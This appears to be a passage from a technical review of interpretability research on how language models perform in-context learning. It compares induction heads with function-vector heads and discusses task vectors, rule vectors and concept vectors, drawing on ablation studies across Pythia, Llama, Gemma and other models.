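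### Separating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and FV heads in seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head both an induction score and an FV score. For the FV score, they used the average indirect effect, the same quantity that selects heads for a function vector. They then took the top 2% on each score as the model's induction heads and FV heads, a cutoff they borrowed from Todd and colleagues. In numbers of heads, the percentages come to roughly the following:

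| Model | Heads | 2% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 1 | 10 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 26 |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 8 | 77 |
| Pythia 2.8B, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 205 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | 1,200 | 24 | 240 |

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both the induction set and the function-vector (FV) set. In the other five, the sets overlapped by 5–15%, which would be one to three of the 20 heads in each set for a model with 1,024 heads. Induction and FV scores were still correlated. In most models, FV heads averaged around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, or about 50th to 100th place among 1,024 heads, and induction heads had similarly high FV scores. FV heads also tended to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

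Yin and Steinhardt then measured few-shot accuracy after mean-ablating the 1% to 20% of heads with the highest induction or FV scores, and compared the drop with that from ablating random heads. They computed FV scores on 26 tasks and tested accuracy on 19 others. Removing FV heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in large models. But removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones, and the effects of removing FV heads and induction heads converged as more heads were removed. On this evidence alone, induction heads seem to matter a good deal for few-shot tasks, as earlier ablation studies had concluded.

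Some or all of the damage from ablating induction heads could instead come from losing FV heads, because the two scores are correlated. In a model with 1,024 heads, removing the top 20 induction heads leaves nearly all the FV heads in place. Removing the top 102 covers the ranks where a typical FV head is found, and removing the top 205 probably removes most FV heads.

To test this, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with what they call exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any in the top 2% by FV score and removed the next-ranked head instead. When they removed FV heads, they likewise skipped the top 2% by induction score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as much damage as removing random heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, replacing at most 20 of the 205 removed heads was therefore enough to eliminate nearly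 all the damage specific to induction heads. Removing FV heads still caused a large drop in performance even when the top induction heads were left in place, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size.

This is good evidence that heads with high induction scores and lower FV scores contribute little to few-shot accuracy in larger models. It doesn't show that induction-like attention is unimportant, because the exclusion leaves the top FV heads intact no matter how they attend. If some of those heads find the example answers by matching the current arrow with earlier arrows, the experiment doesn't disrupt that step.

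The FV score is also more closely related to the outcome than the induction score is. It measures how much a head changes few-shot answers, although on other tasks, while the induction score measures a head's attention on random tokens. This gave FV heads an advantage when the two types were compared on few-shot answers. That could explain part of the gap between them, but it doesn't explain why induction heads did no better than random heads.

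The trend with size is less certain for the smallest models. In Pythia 70M, removing either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy, but the top 2% of heads in that model is a single head. Its FV scores were also very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest it may be too small for FV heads to emerge. Across the 12 models, neither score rose clearly with size. Llama 2 7B also had low FV scores, yet removing its FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing its induction heads. The highest FV scores were in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, which have unusually wide heads for their size. The scores of individual heads would therefore have been a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses when the whole group is removed.

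### Why the two measures give opposite answers

When measured by token-loss difference, the result reversed in all but the smallest models, even with exclusion, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, neither kind of head had much more effect than random heads. Olsson and colleagues' strongest causal evidence came from small attention-only models, so the results don't directly conflict.

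This is partly because an induction head has more earlier text in which to find a match when the token is later in a document, so copying helps more to predict the 500th token than the 50th.

The comparison between FV heads and induction heads also depends on where in the text the loss is measured. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) removed 9% of the heads from models of about three billion parameters and recorded the increase in loss at every position. After the first few tokens, removing FV heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did early in the text. The increase from removing FV heads then mostly leveled off, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing with position.

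The token-loss difference is early loss minus late loss, so an equal increase at both positions cancels out. In an invented example, removing FV heads adds 0.30 nats of loss at the 50th token and 0.32 at the 500th, while removing induction heads adds 0.05 and 0.20. The token-loss difference falls by only 0.02 in the first case and by 0.15 in the second, even though the FV heads mattered more at both positions. Kapl and colleagues found this pattern in their ordinary model, where FV heads remained more important for predicting late tokens but induction heads had the larger effect on the token-loss difference.

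A large effect on the token-loss difference shows that a head becomes more useful as the text gets longer. But a head that is useful throughout, perhaps because it carries information about the kind of text or task, can have almost no effect on this measure.

### Do induction heads turn into function-vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads at eight training checkpoints for each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before leveling off or declining slightly. FV heads appeared around step 16,000, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, well before there were strong FV heads, and kept improving.

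Many of the heads that became strong function-vector (FV) heads had high induction scores early in training. Their induction scores fell as their FV scores rose. But the heads that became top induction heads had low FV scores throughout training.

One conjecture is that some heads first learn induction, a simple matching procedure that helps somewhat on few-shot tasks, and training then converts them into more effective FV heads. This fits the order of events, the deeper position of FV heads, and the small effect of removing the remaining induction heads, which would be the ones that never converted. But some FV heads had low induction scores at every checkpoint, and the conjecture doesn't explain how those heads developed. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing it directly by removing induction heads during training and seeing whether FV heads still develop.

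The other conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because its attention serves several purposes, even though it can still do induction. Yin and Steinhardt think their ablations count against this, because removing FV heads without high induction scores still does a lot of damage. But if mixing lowers the induction score, a low score can't show that a head has stopped doing induction. The exclusion control also skips only the top 2% of heads by induction score, so it still removes FV heads at the 90th percentile.

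### The effect of how a model was trained

Kapl and colleagues provide evidence that size alone doesn't determine how much a model relies on induction heads. They trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first was an ordinary dense model with 36 separate layers. The second was a depth-grown model that started with four layers. At intervals, they duplicated its middle four layers until it also had 36, and the copies then trained independently. The third was a looped model that ran a block of eight layers twice on each pass, so it had the same effective depth with 28 distinct layers and about 2.45 billion parameters.

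They removed 1–20% of the heads, or about 6 to 115 out of 576, using exclusion in the same way as Yin and Steinhardt. In the looped model, they counted each application of a head separately. In all three models, removing FV heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the token-loss difference fell more when induction heads were removed. The main few-shot result therefore held in newer models with different training data.

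When Kapl and colleagues removed larger numbers of induction heads, however, the grown and looped models lost more than the dense one on both measures. For late tokens, induction heads became more important than FV heads in these two models. The grown model ended training with higher induction scores and lower FV scores than the dense model. The looped model's induction scores were close to the dense model's, but it relied more on its induction heads. They trained only one copy of each model, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

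They traced individual heads and found that the 12 strongest induction heads in the grown model descended from four heads in the original four-layer network. Ten of the 12 came from just two of those four. FV heads showed the same pattern less strongly, with 12 heads descending from eight. Twelve heads with the same role may therefore have been learned separately or have descended from a few earlier heads, which makes head counts harder to interpret.

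Training data can also change induction heads. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation for all models of a given size. They trained some models only on natural text. For others, they added snippets to the text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens again, by the tokens in reverse, or by either at random. Half of the natural passages came with a snippet at the start of training, and this rate fell steadily to zero by the end.

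In the two smaller sizes, training on the snippets produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers, but barely changed few-shot performance. At 0.5 billion parameters, for example, the best snippet-trained model averaged 23.9 on 14 standard benchmarks and the ordinary model averaged 23.6. At one billion parameters, the ordinary model developed more induction heads than the comparison models and clearly did best on a set of 19 simple few-shot tasks.

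These results are weak evidence against the idea that induction heads are precursors of FV heads. If they are precursors, producing induction heads more readily might be expected to help, and the results show no sign that it does. But Sabry and Belz did not measure FV heads, and training on repeated random tokens may teach a head only literal copying. The snippets also replaced natural text, and the models trained on them were worse at predicting ordinary text at every size.

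Sabry and Belz removed the top induction head in each layer, or 30 of the 720 heads in their largest model. In the ordinary version, the average score on the simple few-shot tasks fell by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. In the three snippet-trained versions, it fell by 8.7–14.5%. They conclude that natural text produces fewer induction heads, but ones the model depends on, while the snippets produce redundant ones. These results may not contradict Yin and Steinhardt, because Sabry and Belz didn't exclude FV heads, and the drop may have come from heads that score high on both the induction and FV measures. The measurements are also noisy. In the smallest ordinary model, removing random heads raised the score by 17%.

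### Recognizing the labels and choosing between them

Another way to divide the heads is by what they contribute to the answer. Suppose a prompt labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". The model has to identify these two words as the possible answers and pick the right one for the new review. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, call these two parts task recognition and task learning, and look for separate heads behind each.

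Let $a$ be a head's output at the last position, $u_y$ the unembedding vector of label $y$, and $P$ the projection onto the space that the label vectors span. With $y^*$ as the correct label, the two scores are

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{mean}_{y \neq y^*}\; a\cdot(u_{y^*} - u_y)}{\lVert Pa \rVert}$$

The recognition score is high when a head writes a lot in the directions of the labels. The learning score is high when that output favors the correct label over the others. A head that raises "positive" and "negative" equally can have a high recognition score and a learning score of zero. Because the learning score is a ratio, a head that writes very little can still rank near the top if its output favors the correct label. Like direct logit attribution, both scores miss heads that act only through later components.

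Yang and colleagues tested the split on seven classification datasets with eight examples per prompt, mainly in Llama 3 8B, where the top 3% is about 31 heads. Removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. Removing the learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model still mostly answered with one of the labels but chose the wrong one more often.

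Changing the prompts confirmed the split. When the letters in the example texts were scrambled, leaving no relation between text and label to learn, removing the learning heads barely mattered. Removing the recognition heads mattered much less when the labels were replaced with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", which also suggests that those heads are partly specific to the original label words.

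Induction heads resembled recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for recognition, but only around the middle for learning, as a random set would. Removing them also made the model stop producing valid labels. This makes sense for classification because the labels are already in the prompt. An induction head that attends to "positive" and "negative" after earlier colons and copies both identifies the allowed answers, but not which one is correct.

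The large effect of removing induction heads here conflicts with Yin and Steinhardt's results, but two differences between the experiments could explain this. Yang and colleagues did not exclude FV heads from removal, and all their tasks in this test had a fixed set of labels that appears in the prompt. They also cite Yin and Steinhardt as evidence that induction and FV heads overlap strongly, but that paper found that the two scores were correlated and the top-scoring sets overlapped very little.

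On prompts without examples, adding the summed outputs of the recognition heads raised classification accuracy to the few-shot level, while adding those of the learning heads helped less. The learning heads worked better when the task was to produce positive or negative film reviews. A function vector that does well on classification may therefore mostly carry the set of allowed answers. That can't be enough for antonyms, where each query has a different answer.

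### Does the circuit grow with the model?

If larger models need more heads for the same task, a small circuit will cover less of the mechanism as models grow. Two studies seem to disagree about whether this happens.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used a gradient-based method to estimate the importance of each connection between components, then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The four tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a pronoun's gender, making a verb agree with its subject, and giving a year later than the one in the prompt. Larger models tended to have larger circuits on all four tasks. The correlation between model size and the number of components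 in the circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for names and verbs, and 0.9 for years.

These counts combine heads and MLPs, so they don't show whether more heads share each role. They are also averaged over all training checkpoints, including early ones when the model could not yet do the task. And a correlation doesn't show how fast circuits grow, so a circuit could get larger while making up a shrinking share of the model. Tigges and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm in models from 160 million parameters up on the names task, the case they examined most closely, so larger models may use more components to do much the same thing.

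Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, reports that induction needs only 3 to 11 heads in models up to about a billion active parameters. The test text is random filler that contains the token pair "A B" and ends with a second "A". A head counts as part of the circuit if it attends to "B" at least 50 times as much as to a typical other position. In a 256-token sequence, that threshold is a little under a fifth of the head's attention. Xu then set these heads' outputs to zero and checked whether the model could still predict "B".

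| Model | Heads | Induction heads | Share | Accuracy before removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 144 | 3–6 | 2–4% | 16.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| OLMoE (1B active, 7B total) | 256 | 4 | 1.6% | 4.8% |

Removing the heads brought accuracy to nearly zero in every model, but in the larger models accuracy was already 5% or less before the removal. The test is unstable at that level. In Pythia 1B, removing 11 random heads from the relevant layers raised accuracy to 36% in one draw, and accuracy ranged from under 1% to 28% in eight further draws. But removing the four OLMoE heads also hurt predictions of repeated words in natural text far more than removing random heads did.

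The count of induction heads also depends on the cutoff. In Pythia 1B, three heads met the cutoff of 50 times the typical attention, but Xu had to lower it to 10 times and remove 11 heads before accuracy reached exactly zero. In OLMo 1B, two heads accounted for nearly the whole effect. These counts exclude the previous-token heads that induction depends on. Each of the three largest models had eight or nine of those, and removing them destroyed induction just as thoroughly.

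The table is also weaker evidence for a fixed circuit size than it appears. Pythia 410M has three times as many heads as Pythia 1B and nearly four times as many induction heads, so within that family the number of induction heads roughly follows the total number of heads. Parameter count is a poor guide here because Pythia 1B has few, wide heads. Xu counted all heads with some recognizable attention pattern, and that number also grew with the total. They made up 17–19% of heads in three models from 124 to 410 million parameters.

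Tigges and colleagues and Xu count different things, so their results can both be true. The larger circuits contain every component needed to keep most of the performance on a task with several steps, including components that contribute little. The circuits of 3 to 11 heads contain only heads that strongly show one attention pattern, which is one step of a longer process. As a model grows, it could keep a few highly specialized induction heads while spreading the rest of the computation over more components.

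Neither count comes from few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt's number of FV heads doesn't show whether larger models need more heads for these tasks, because they define FV heads as a fixed percentage, the top 2%, which gives 1 head in Pythia 70M and 20 in Llama 2 7B.

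## How task information is spread over examples, positions and prompt formats

Todd and colleagues and Yin and Steinhardt ranked attention heads by what they write at the last token of a prompt. The task information in that output comes from several examples at different positions in the prompt. A prompt can also present the same task as an instruction or a multiple-choice question. If the information from the examples combines in a simple way, a single summary at the last token loses little. If the examples interact, or if each format produces its own kind of vector, a vector or set of heads measured on one kind of prompt may generalize poorly to another.

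### Adding up the examples

Researchers usually average a function vector over many prompts, which hides the contribution of any one example. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* instead takes the summed output of the FV heads on a single prompt and tries to rebuild it from one part per example. To get the part for example $i$, the researchers blocked attention so that the last token could attend only to that example and the query, and summed the outputs of the same heads. This gave a sub-vector $v_i$. They then looked for weights $w_i$ such that

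$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

They fitted the weights by least squares to a whole batch of prompts at once, so a five-example prompt has five weights, one for each example position, whatever words the examples contain.

For one head on one prompt, the output is always a weighted sum over the examples, $\sum_i A_i u_i$, plus a term for the query, where $A_i$ is the head's total attention to example $i$ and $u_i$ is what it reads there. But a softmax over all positions determines each $A_i$, so changing one example can change the attention to all the others, and each head divides its attention differently. The fit tests whether one fixed set of weights can replace these varying attention values across 20 heads in the main model and every prompt in the batch.

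The vectors rebuilt with fixed weights were close to the originals. In Gemma 2 2B, with three or five examples per prompt, their mean cosine similarity with the originals was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. The mean $R^2$, the share of variation explained, was at least 0.875. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* reports that, on prompts without examples, the rebuilt vectors recovered at least 97% of the originals' accuracy. A smaller check with 20 examples, on two tasks and two models, found cosine similarities of 0.85–0.97 and 82–112% of the original accuracy.

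Much of this fit comes from what all prompts for a task have in common. Rebuilding each vector from the sub-vectors of *other* prompts still often gave a cosine similarity of 0.80–0.85 and an $R^2$ of 0.70–0.80. A sum of near-copies of one task vector will resemble that vector almost regardless of how the model combines examples. The better evidence for additivity is that using each prompt's own sub-vectors reduced the unexplained variation from roughly 20–30% to at most 12.5%.

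### How the examples affect one another

The examples' contributions can add up even if the examples influence each other's weights. To test for this influence, the researchers built prompts in which some examples fit two tasks. For the past tense, "let → let" is ambiguous because it could also be an example of copying, unlike "make → made". They used about two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one, and compared ordinary runs with runs in which the examples could not attend to one another.

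In one set of prompts, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. The FV heads put 32% of their attention on those three when the examples were isolated and 61% in ordinary runs. Even in isolation, each of the three received more attention than its neighbors. An unambiguous example evidently attracts some attention by itself, but most of the preference develops only when the model can compare the examples.

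The fitted weights also shifted toward the unambiguous examples. In five-example prompts for the past tense, the two unambiguous examples had weights of 0.21 and 0.32 in isolation and 0.39 and 0.50 in ordinary runs. The weight of the last example, which was ambiguous, fell from 0.35 to about zero. An example like "let → let" therefore does not contribute a fixed amount to the function vector. The unambiguous examples were always second and fourth in these prompts, so the fitted weights would presumably fail on prompts with a different order.

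An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier position to determine where it attends, then reads a value vector from each position. Context could therefore improve a function vector by changing where the FV heads attend, through the query and key vectors, or what they read, through the value vectors. The researchers tested all four combinations of query and key vectors from either kind of run with value vectors from either kind, and measured the accuracy of the resulting function vectors.

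The ambiguous tasks gave 180 combinations of model, task and prompt layout. In 146 of them, context improved accuracy by at least five percentage points by changing where the heads attended. In only three combinations, it did so solely by changing what they read. On ordinary tasks, where every example fits equally well, neither change improved accuracy by that much in 48 of 90 combinations. Attention on these tasks depended mainly on position. Later examples received more of it, and context made the distribution more even.

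For most ambiguous tasks, attention's preference for unambiguous examples depended more on the other examples than on the query word, except in capitalization, where the query word mattered more. The general pattern fits the two-step account of Hendel and colleagues, in which the model first condenses the examples and then applies the result to the query. Some theoretical models of in-context learning instead assume that attention favors examples whose inputs resemble the query.

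### Where in the prompt a usable task vector forms

A token position can contain information about the task without holding a state that would make the model perform the task. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested for both properties in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and found similar results in Qwen3. Each example in their prompts had an input after "Q:" and an answer after "A:", so the same formatting tokens recurred throughout.

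To test whether the task was *decodable*, they trained a linear classifier on the residual stream at a single token to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained. To test whether it was *transferable*, they copied the state at that token into the matching token of a prompt without examples and checked whether the model then did the task.

After the first complete example, the classifier was almost perfectly accurate at every formatting token. Transfer, however, worked almost exclusively at the colon after "A", just before the answer. At the other formatting tokens, transfer accuracy was close to zero on most tasks, no matter how many examples came before. So a usable task vector forms at one colon, is missing from the tokens that follow, and forms again at the colon before the next answer. This matches the task-execution features of Kharlapenko and colleagues, which were active mostly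 on the arrows.

Decoding remained accurate on a subset of tasks with shared vocabulary, so differences in vocabulary, such as country names in one prompt and verbs in another, don't fully explain the classifier's accuracy. The two properties are also not fully separate. Copying the state from the colon after "Q" into the colon after "A" partly restored performance on some tasks, so the earlier position has some of the information the model needs. Even so, a classifier that identifies "antonyms" at every token is weak evidence of how strongly the model will prefer "small".

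On 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors taken at the colon before the answer restored more accuracy when the prompt contained more examples, and the fraction of few-shot accuracy they restored stayed fairly steady. The two exceptions were counting the color words and counting the fruit words in a list of three. The models got much better at counting with more examples, but after 32 examples the vector still recovered less than half of their few-shot accuracy in all three Gemma models. Function vectors had trouble with these tasks too. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires intermediate steps that the model doesn't condense into one state, or that an inserted vector can't restart.

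### Rules that no single example reveals

One pair such as "France → Paris" is often enough to identify a task, but other rules become clear only from several examples. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models*, gave LLaMA 7B strings of random letters, labeled 1 if they had more than five letters and 0 otherwise. The model needed more than seven examples to pass 80% accuracy on this task, whereas a single example raised its accuracy on country capitals from zero to 70%.

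Inserting a task vector for the string rule left the model near chance. Zheng and colleagues then looked at the answer tokens of the examples, where the last token seemed to get most of its information. They copied the residual stream at every answer token from a normal prompt into a prompt with the same number of examples but random answers. They call these states distributed rule vectors, because each one holds the evidence from its own example. With chance at 50%, accuracy on five tests was as follows:

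| Rule | Normal prompt | Averaged task vector | Rule vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| String length (letters a and b only) | 78% | 61% | 66% |
| String length (all letters) | 72% | 56% | 63% |
| Digit is 5 or more | 64% | 62% | 60% |
| Second number is at least the first, 8 examples | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| Second number is at least the first, 16 examples | 71% | 56% | 61% |

Rule vectors did better than the task vector on four of the five tests and slightly worse on the digit rule. They recovered 43% to 71% of the model's advantage over chance, so they don't capture a good part of what the model does with real examples. The evidence also comes from only one fairly old model.

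A second explanation is that the model compares the new string with each example and chooses the answer of the closest ones, without ever forming a rule. Hendel and colleagues' two-step account rules out this strategy. A result from Zheng and colleagues also counts against a simple version of it. When they removed the information about string length from the rule vectors in the middle layers, accuracy barely fell, so by that point the vectors seem to contain something more abstract than the length of each string.

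In the capitals task, copying the answer tokens worked best in earlier layers and copying the last token worked best in later ones. This suggests the task information is first spread over the answers and then converges on the last token. The string task showed no such convergence.

### Why one vector may not be enough

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose a mathematical explanation for such failures. They conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single example that the model forms as a weighted sum of the real ones. This is plausible because function vectors are additive over examples, and if true, it would limit what one vector can do.

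Their argument uses a simplified transformer with linear attention, meaning attention without the softmax. Inputs and outputs are vectors, and a task is a matrix $W$ that turns an input $x$ into the output $y = Wx$. From $n$ examples, one layer of such a model effectively estimates the matrix as

$$\hat W \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

and applies it to the query. Each term $y_i x_i^\top$ has rank one, so it turns every input into some multiple of $y_i$. A sum of $n$ terms can have rank up to $n$ and can therefore send different inputs in different directions. Now suppose a task vector replaces the examples with a single blend, whose input is $\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and whose output is $\bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$. The estimate becomes $\bar y \bar x^\top$, which has rank one, and every answer is a multiple of $\bar y$.

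Swapping the case of a letter shows the problem. Let "a" be the vector $(1,0)$ and "A" the vector $(0,1)$. The two examples "a → A" and "A → a" give

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps the two letters correctly. An equal blend of the same examples has $(1,1)$ as both its input and its output, and its matrix is

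$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This turns both "a" and "A" into $(1,1)$, an even mixture of the two cases. No other weights would help. If a rank-one matrix sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, both vectors must lie on the same line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$, so $c$ must be 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks a rank-one matrix can perform are therefore copying ($y = x$) and negation ($y = -x$).

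Llama 7B's results largely matched this prediction. With ten examples it swapped case perfectly, but with a task vector it got only 55% right, usually producing the right letter without reliably choosing the case. With task vectors it also scored 91% on converting letters to uppercase, 99% on converting them to lowercase, and 98% on copying. On antonyms, which Dong and colleagues treat as a case of negation, it scored 73% with a task vector and 83% with examples.

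The results on the other two-way tasks are harder to interpret because the model also did poorly when it had the examples. It translated between English and French with more than 80% accuracy in either direction alone. When the prompt mixed the two directions, accuracy was 54% with examples and 35% with the vector, so part of the vector's low accuracy comes from the difficulty of the mixed task.

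Taken literally, the argument would also rule out converting letters to uppercase, which a task vector does well. Converting 26 different letters requires a matrix of high rank if the letters have independent vectors. The task vector probably works because the later layers already map each letter to its capital, so the vector only has to select that operation. A weaker version of the argument seems more plausible for real models. One vector can select one operation that the model has learned, but has trouble selecting between two operations depending on the query. Antonyms would then be easy because "give the opposite" covers both directions, whether or not opposites are negatives of each other inside the model.

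If one blended example is too few, several should help. Dong and colleagues inserted a separate task vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt in Llama 13B. This was 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points more accurate on two-way tasks than inserting a single vector at the last arrow. The difference is in the expected direction but small compared with the gap on swapping case.

### Tasks with several parts

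In longer answers, the model may have to do different tasks at different points. Li and colleagues tested prompts in which each input word called for a different task, such as giving an antonym for the first word. Inserting the vector from the colon before the answer restored only the first subtask. Vectors for the later subtasks formed at the commas in the answer, just before the model needed them. Inserting vectors at the commas alone did not fully restore the later subtasks, and Li and colleagues suspect that these subtasks are represented across both the colon and the commas.

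In some tasks where the model repeated one operation or rearranged a whole list, a single vector at the colon supported the entire answer, so length alone did not cause the failure. The vector for a simple antonym task differed measurably from the vector for a longer task with antonyms as its first step, even though both led to the same first word. The colon may already hold some information about the later steps, but too little to make the model carry them out.

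Most of these experiments use a few dozen tasks with one-word answers, which may make task vectors look more general than they are. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) built 3,096 tasks from a public collection of instructions, each with at least 30 input-output pairs. They tested Llama 3 8B with seven examples per prompt. Because many of the tasks have no single right answer, another language model graded each output from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness.

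A vector from the 15th layer worked best overall, but how well it worked varied a lot between tasks. It did well on translating a sentence into French, putting a sentence in the imperative, and classifying "World Cup football results" as sports. It failed at sorting "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type and at labeling the part of speech of every word in a sentence, although the model could do both when given examples. Both tasks need a separate decision for each part of the input. Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores, so the vector often led the model to give the right kind of answer but not the correct one.

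Tikhonov and colleagues had the model extract the color, city and model name from descriptions of cars and write them as three labeled fields. They tried to restore this behavior either by inserting one task vector before the answer or by inserting a new vector at each step, taken from the corresponding point in an example's answer. Across 100 descriptions, they measured the probability of the correct token at six points, covering the three field names and the three values. With one vector, the average probabilities ranged from 0.00 to 0.55 and were almost identical to those with no vector. With a new vector at each step, they ranged from 0.42 to 0.93.

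The results for the field names are weak evidence of a subtask vector. The names never change, so a state taken just before "city" in one answer may only contain the prediction "city". The results for the values are stronger evidence. In one case, a vector came from an example whose car was green, and the model still wrote "red" for the red car in the new description. That vector must have represented something like "give the color", since a stored answer would have produced "green".

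Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) found that adding simpler vectors can approximate the vector for a complex task. They studied models that process both images and text, using visual reasoning tasks with clearly defined subtasks. Their finding doesn't contradict the results on cars, because a sum can approximate the state at one position even if the model needs further states later in its answer.

### Instructions and examples

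"Give the opposite of each word" and a list of antonym pairs specify the same task. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) asked whether they also produce the same function vector. For few-shot prompts, they ranked heads using Todd and colleagues' method. For instructions, they replaced that method's shuffled examples with uninformative text, such as an instruction for another task or an encyclopedia passage, and measured how much each head's average output under the real instruction raised the probability of the right answer.

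Function vectors from instructions raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the two kinds of prompt shared only seven of their top 20 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and only four in Llama 3.1 8B. Chance would give less than one shared head in either model, so the two sets are clearly related. The differences between them probably aren't noise in the ranking, because the top instruction heads changed little when Davidson and colleagues used longer instructions or another kind of uninformative text.

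A function vector generally lost less accuracy when its heads were chosen on instructions and their outputs were taken from examples than in the opposite case. The heads that matter for instructions therefore seem to play a minor part when the model learns from examples, and the heads that matter for examples seem to play an even smaller part when it follows instructions. The top instruction heads also had lower scores than the top example heads, which suggests that the model uses more heads to interpret an instruction.

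Adding both function vectors usually gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone. Adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models and tests, so some of the benefit comes from the stronger intervention. The two vectors may also contain complementary information.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

Changing the format of the examples has a different effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals. Each relation was presented in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

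Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Within a format, function vectors were very similar even when the relations differed. In Llama 3.1 70B, their mean cosine similarity within a format was 0.90. Opiełka and colleagues still found the same FV heads when they inserted head outputs from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice prompts, so the same heads produce different vectors in the two formats. In contrast, the model uses mostly different heads for instructions than for examples.

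Two nearly orthogonal vectors can still share a component. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part for "antonym", which is the same in both formats, and a part for the format, which is orthogonal to the antonym part and to the other format's part. If the antonym part makes up a tenth of each vector's squared length, the cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.1. The vectors should also differ somewhat because the formats require different outputs. A vector that makes the model answer an open-ended question with the word "small" would be wrong for a multiple-choice question, where the answer is the letter of an option, such as "(b)".

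Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to find heads that represent the relation regardless of format. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They then measured how well these similarities matched a table with 1 for pairs about the same relation and 0 for all others. A head scores high if its outputs on two antonym prompts are similar even when one is in French or multiple-choice. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector.

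The two methods selected almost entirely different heads, though in similar layers. In each of the four models, the methods had between zero and four of their top 20 heads in common. They overlapped more with a looser cutoff. In Llama 3.1 8B, they had 28 of their top 100 heads in common, compared with about ten expected by chance.

Opiełka and colleagues then tested both kinds of vector on prompts that mixed examples of one relation with examples of English-to-French translation. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B tended to continue with the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability when they added an antonym vector from each format:

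| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | start of a French antonym, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vectors reproduced the format they came from along with the relation. Across relations and models, they had larger effects than concept vectors when the formats matched, but concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed.

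Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, and patching concept heads into prompts with corrupted examples did not restore the right answers. The vectors seem to strengthen a relation already in the prompt, but they can't introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads might detect the relation and pass it on to the FV heads, or might form a separate backup mechanism. Their experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

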